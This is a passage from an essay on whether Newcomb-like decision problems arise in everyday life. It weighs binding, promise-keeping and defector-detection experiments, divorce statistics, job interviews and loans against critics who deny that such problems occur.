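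It also matters what kind of binding Joe's vow involved. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes an extra act, available now, that takes you straight to the outcome of a plan from willpower, the ability to make a plan and carry it through. Causal decision theorists can welcome the extra act, but willpower doesn't help them, because someone who carries out a plan that CDT forbids has stopped following CDT. So Joe could have remained a causal decision theorist if his vow made leaving impossible, but if he was free to leave and would stay through willpower, he had changed theories, as Academian says.

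Some philosophers defend the standard theories by arguing that when a theory leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves, that inability is to blame. Meacham rejects this because a problem in which you can bind yourself is a different problem. The fact that people would have been fine in that problem doesn't excuse the advice they got in this one. Binding also doesn't always help causal decision theorists. If the predictor made its prediction before they were born, nothing they do can influence it, so they still take both boxes.

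Meacham describes an alternative, cohesive decision theory, under which you should do whatever you would have bound yourself to do, even if you never bound yourself. An unhappy Joe should then stay even without a vow, provided that a vow would have been worth making. This supports Academian's wider complaint about CDT, even though Joe's case wasn't Newcomb's problem. But the theory evaluates plans using your initial beliefs and values, and it isn't obvious which earlier self should count. One commenter imagined that Joe had decided at eighteen never to marry because being single was too much fun. If Joe the husband must honour the policy of Joe the suitor, the commenter asked, why may the suitor ignore the eighteen-year-old's? Meacham offers a version that uses your current values with your initial beliefs, which would release Joe from the teenager's tastes. Joe might still have to act on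 the suitor's 90% confidence that the marriage would be happy.

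## Whether such problems are common in everyday life

Whatever we call Joe's problem, it can be common only if people like Joe can bind themselves and people like Kate can tell whether they have. The commenters argued about both points with hardly any evidence, but psychologists and economists have studied both.

### Whether Joe could keep his vow

In the comments on *Newcomb's problem happened to me*, JGWeissman estimated a roughly 95% chance that Joe and Kate would divorce if Joe became unhappy, because Joe was running his new decision theory on "hostile hardware". Another reader replied that fewer than 95% of unhappy marriages end in divorce. JGWeissman hadn't looked up any statistics, but was confident that 95% was closer to the truth than Kate's zero.

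Nobody in the thread had the figure needed to settle how common such problems are. Someone found that 45% to 50% of first marriages in America end in divorce, but that figure covers happy and unhappy marriages alike. *Does Divorce Make People Happy?*, a study of unhappy spouses, found that some do stay together, and that two out of three of those were happily married five years later. The spouses who divorced were younger and had lower household incomes, so we can't assume that their marriages would have recovered too. But if Joe's marriage had similar odds of recovering, the −125 would overstate his loss, and even a causal decision theorist might wait to see whether the marriage improved.

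Academian called the question of whether some humans can precommit "a big open problem". A critic saw no reason to believe that people can do so reliably over decades without outside constraints, and suggested a prenuptial agreement requiring Joe and Kate to give away or burn much of their property if they divorced. Divorce would have to be expensive for both of them, because otherwise Kate would gain by leaving Joe.

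Academian had suggested relying on emotions instead. Another reader agreed that evolution has given us something like one-boxing in our emotions, but added that it would also favour people who look committed and can still change their minds. When the critic objected that such commitments have hardly any strength over decades, this reader replied that they aren't meant to. Emotions work "on a timescale of months to a couple of years", the reader said, and they do so partly by seeming permanent. This concedes a lot, because such emotions might lead Joe to marry but wouldn't keep him in an unhappy marriage twenty years later.

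The idea that emotions bind people is older than the thread. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace it to the economist Thomas Schelling and to Robert Frank's proposal that natural selection shaped love, sympathy, jealousy and rage as internal commitment devices. They also describe their own experiment on anger, in which one player proposed how to split a dollar and the other could accept the split or destroy the whole sum. Before making an offer, the proposer saw a written demand and a short video of the other player, who was actually an actress. When she demanded 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry rather than neutral. When she demanded half, which was believable anyway, her expression made no difference. So an emotion can make a doubtful commitment more credible, at least when the stakes are a dollar.

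*Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) provides some evidence on whether people keep promises that nobody can enforce. Students played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The students got to know each other in groups of three, then made their choices in separate rooms. The researchers added a random amount to each payment so that nobody could work out who had defected. When the rules allowed promises, 29% of economics students and 26% of other students defected. When the rules forbade promises, 72% and 47% did.

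Most people therefore cooperated after a chance to promise, even though they could have broken their word in secret. But defecting would have earned them only an extra dollar, and they had to resist the temptation only once, soon after the conversation. Joe would have to resist a much larger temptation for years.

### Whether Kate could tell

The researchers recorded several of the groups that could make promises. Every player in those groups promised to cooperate, so no one could tell from a promise alone who would do it. Kate would have the same difficulty and would have to judge a suitor by his character, because any suitor who wants to marry her will say that he is certain.

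In another experiment published in 1993, Frank, Gilovich and Regan had 99 students talk in groups of three for half an hour, knowing they would play a prisoner's dilemma afterwards, and then predict each other's choices. Their predictions were better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and pooled them with this one and two other replications. Across the six studies, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner cooperated as when the partner defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). Random guessing would give a ratio of 1.

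If Kate were equally good at recognising sincere and insincere proposals, a ratio of 2.19 would make her right about 60% of the time, above the 52.9% needed on Joe's numbers. However, the players tended to expect too much cooperation. If Kate erred in the same way and believed 90% of sincere proposals, she would also believe about 80% of insincere ones at the same ratio, and Joe would do very slightly better by keeping his option to leave.

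The ability also seems to be fragile. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), which had the largest groups of the three new studies, 105 students chatted in threes for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. Their predictions of who would defect were no better than chance. Crossed arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face, which earlier research had linked to untrustworthiness, didn't predict defection either. Kate at least knew what she was trying to find out, and presumably knew Joe much better than the students knew each other.

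People who predict others' choices better than chance may not be reading the individual. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) filmed players for a few seconds just before they chose, and asked people around the world to guess their choices. Raters who saw a video or a photo beat chance, but videos worked no better than photos, and neither worked better than telling raters only whether the player was a man or a woman. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012) had people watch a prisoner's dilemma on a television show and estimate each player's chance of cooperating. The estimates were only seven percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors.

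This supports a critic's complaint in the thread that Kate can do no better than look up the divorce rate for couples like them. Such figures can be informative, since *Will This Marriage Last?*, an older Time article, reports that factors already present at the wedding can raise the odds of divorce to 70% or lower them to nearly 20%. But Joe's age and family history are the same whether he is sincere or not. If Kate went by statistics alone, she would believe sincere and insincere proposals equally often, and Joe would gain nothing from sincerity. With a 50% chance of being believed either way, a sincere proposal is worth 40 and an insincere one 45.

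All the experiments concern a choice that is minutes away, which is different from predicting whether someone will leave a marriage decades later. Joe's calculation depends only on the easier skill of seeing whether he is certain now, because Kate accepts him if she can see that he is. But her rule makes sense for her only if men who are certain when they propose are more likely to stay.

A survey in *When Every Relationship Is Above Average* (Baker and Emery, 1993) gives some reason to doubt this. The respondents were 137 first-time applicants for marriage licences in a Virginia city, most of whom had married by the time they replied. Their median estimate of how many American couples who married would eventually divorce was 50%, which matched the best estimate for the 1980s. Their median estimate of their own chance of divorce was 0%, so at least half thought they had no chance of divorcing.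 If the national estimate held for this group and all of those people were right, virtually everyone else would have to divorce. It is much more likely that some of those who were certain were wrong, though presumably sincere.

Knowing more about divorce may not make people more realistic about their own marriages. Law students who had just taken a course in family law were no more realistic than students who were about to start it. Joe failed Kate's test because he was unusually realistic and admitted to a 10% risk. Kate might have had more reason to worry about suitors who passed it easily.

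### Job interviews and loans

Even if Joe's story is true and Kate could read him, it is only one example. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014) that such problems are the norm in everyday life. People constantly use faces, posture and tone of voice, which are hard to control, to decide whom to trust, hire or live with. Soares argues that these impressions cause trouble for CDT as long as they correlate with what you will do.

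His main example is a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether they then act boldly or timidly. A candidate who comes across as shy doesn't get it either way, and if they try to be bold they also get laughed at, which costs the equivalent of $10.

| | Comes across as confident | Comes across as shy |
|---|---|---|
| Acts boldly | $100,000 | −$10 |
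| Acts timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

Timidity weakly dominates boldness, just as insincerity did for Joe. A causal decision theorist who can't tell what the interviewer thinks will therefore act timidly. But in Soares's example, candidates who know that they will be timid come across as shy, and those who know that they will be bold come across as confident. If this holds with probability p for both kinds of candidate, boldness has the higher expected value whenever

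p × 100,000 − (1 − p) × 10 > (1 − p) × 100,000,

which means that p only has to exceed 50.0025%. The threshold is so low because the embarrassment costs next to nothing compared with the job.

Soares admits that a causal decision theorist who knew about the interview in advance would commit to being bold. This brings the example closer to Joe's case than to the standard problem, because preparing for the interview causes the good impression. He also admits that many situations of this kind cause no trouble for CDT, because what other people know about you affects your payoffs too little. When he worked at Google, he tailored his project pitches to what he thought would appeal to each team lead, and he says this put the team leads in Newcomblike scenarios. But he doesn't suggest that any of them would have been better off with a different decision theory.

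One of Soares's readers thought that correlation was far too general a test. If a gene caused both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, smokers would get cancer more often, but quitting wouldn't protect anyone. The reader concluded that Soares had to show that the signals people pick up would change if your disposition changed. Soares's definition does include this condition, in a parenthesis, but he doesn't show that everyday impressions meet it, and some people look honest whatever they are planning.

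Another reader imagined a driver who rescues a stranded hitchhiker because the hitchhiker's face shows that he will pay once they reach town. If someone in town gives the hitchhiker a new argument for not paying, he can act on it without having looked any less honest earlier. This objection is stronger in Joe's case, because he would have decades to come across new arguments for leaving.

SilasBarta, another LessWrong user, had proposed an even broader definition in 2011. Roughly, a problem is Newcomblike if you can get a larger benefit only by being someone who would accept a loss in some circumstances. Joe's case fits, since he could marry Kate only if he would stay even when unhappy. SilasBarta also counted resisting the temptation to shoplift or to cheat in exams. But plenty of people cheat and still benefit from a system that relies on honesty, so these cases don't meet the "only" condition.

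Lending is a better example, because lenders try to predict what each applicant will do. *Newcomb’s Paradox occurs in real life*, an April 2026 post on the blog A Trivial Knot, considers a loan of $1,000 today that the borrower must repay with $1,200 in a year. In the post's Newcomb version of the loan, you pay $1,200 next year to play. The first box gives you $1,200 next year, and the second gives you $1,000 today if the predictor foresaw that you would take only the second box. One-boxing corresponds to repaying the loan and two-boxing to defaulting. A defaulter breaks even if the predictor foresaw the default and gains $1,000 if it didn't. Someone who repays gets $1,000 now at a cost of $1,200 later, which may be a good deal for a person who needs the money today.

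The post doesn't discuss what happens to an honest borrower whom the predictor misjudges. In the box version, this person owes $1,200 and gets nothing, whereas a real applicant who can't get a loan owes nothing. Once this is corrected, the loan looks much more like Joe's marriage, because you decide whether to repay after you have the money, as Joe decides whether to stay after Kate has married him. CDT and EDT would both recommend defaulting if it carried no penalty.

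The post also says that a "moderately decent predictor" is enough for the exchange to work, but this depends on how much you gain by defaulting. Suppose that having the $1,000 now is worth $100 more to you than the repayment will cost. An honest loan is then worth $100 to you, and a default is worth $1,000. Honesty is the better choice only if the lender is more than ten times as likely to lend to you if you are honest, whereas in Joe's case a ratio of nine to eight was enough. Few lenders could reach that ratio by prediction alone. They can also sue defaulters or damage their credit records, but a causal decision theorist already accepts those as reasons to repay.

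### The case that Newcomb's problem never happens

Bermúdez, whose five conditions exclude Joe's case, argues that the other real-life candidates fail too. His main argument is a version of the "tickle defence". In the smoking example, the gene makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, the "tickle". You know whether you have this urge before you decide, so you learn nothing more about your genes from lighting a cigarette. EDT, like CDT, therefore gives you no reason to abstain.

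Lewis objected that people don't always know their own motives. Bermúdez replies that you face Newcomb's problem only if you can work out what each theory recommends, which requires knowing your own probabilities and preferences. The tickle defence requires no more self-knowledge than this. The reply is convincing when the correlation comes from a gene or an urge, but less so when a predictor follows your reasoning to its conclusion, because you can know all your motives and still not have worked out what you will do.

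The defence works well against Soares's interview if candidates can feel they are coming across as shy. They then know they have lost the job, so under EDT they should also be timid and save the $10. The defence doesn't affect Joe's actual proposal, because his sincerity helped to cause Kate's answer, but it does threaten the altered story in which she made up her mind before he deliberated. If she based her decision on his love for her and his record of keeping promises, both of which he already knew about, he would learn nothing new about her answer by giving up the option to leave. He might as well keep it.

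Other critics think the standard problem is impossible. Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, cites the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who once accepted Newcomb problems as genuine decisions but later compared them to Escher's staircase, a drawing in which each part looks right but the whole couldn't exist. Slezak argues that real-life analogues have distracted people from the problem's defining feature, the peculiar link between your choice and the contents of a box that someone has already filled. The link between Joe's proposal and Kate's answer isn't peculiar, so on this view his story doesn't help us understand the original.

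The blogger Thiago Coelho has argued since 2025 that Newcomb's problem never occurs. In his view, you can't know that your choice will match the prediction unless you know what you will choose, which you don't know while you are still deciding. This seems too strict, because we can trust a weather forecaster with a good record before we know either the forecast or the weather.

Coelho's later post, *Newcomb’s problem is incoherent* (2026), has a neater argument, based on four assumptions that can't all be true:

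1. You know that the predictor is accurate.
2. You know that you will do what you think best.
3. You know what you think best.
4. You don't know what the predictor foresaw.

If you conclude that one-boxing is best, you can infer from the first two assumptions that the predictor foresaw this and that the million is in the box. But then you know the prediction, and taking both boxes now looks better. If you conclude instead that two-boxing is best, you can infer that the box is empty, so again you know the prediction.

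The four assumptions do conflict, but the original puzzle doesn't need them all at once. At first you don't know which choice you think is best, and you can infer the prediction only after working that out. As in the transparent-box version, only a follower of EDT who had settled on one box would then have a reason to reconsider. None of this counts against Joe's case, because an unhappy Joe knows that Kate said yes. Coelho accepts that situations where you know the prediction are coherent, but doesn't consider them true Newcomb problems.

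The philosopher R. A. Briggs takes a more moderate position in the abstract of a talk, *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, arguing that cases in which the decision rules disagree are rare. This is compatible with much of what Soares says. The situations he counts, in which other people act on what they can tell about your decisions, are certainly common, but he accepts that CDT handles many of them.

Briggs adds that we can often deal with the remaining cases by changing other parts of the problem's description, without deciding which rule is right. This objection bears most directly on Joe. A prenuptial agreement or a strong enough conscience could change his payoffs so that staying was the right choice under CDT. One commenter suggested changing what counts as sincerity by grading it from 0 to 1, where 0.9 might mean that Joe would put up with any amount of bad cooking but would leave if Kate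 tried to stab him. Kate's chance of saying yes would rise with the grade, and Joe could offer the strongest promise he expected to keep. Kate would have to accept less than certainty, but the survey of newlyweds suggests that such certainty is unreliable anyway.
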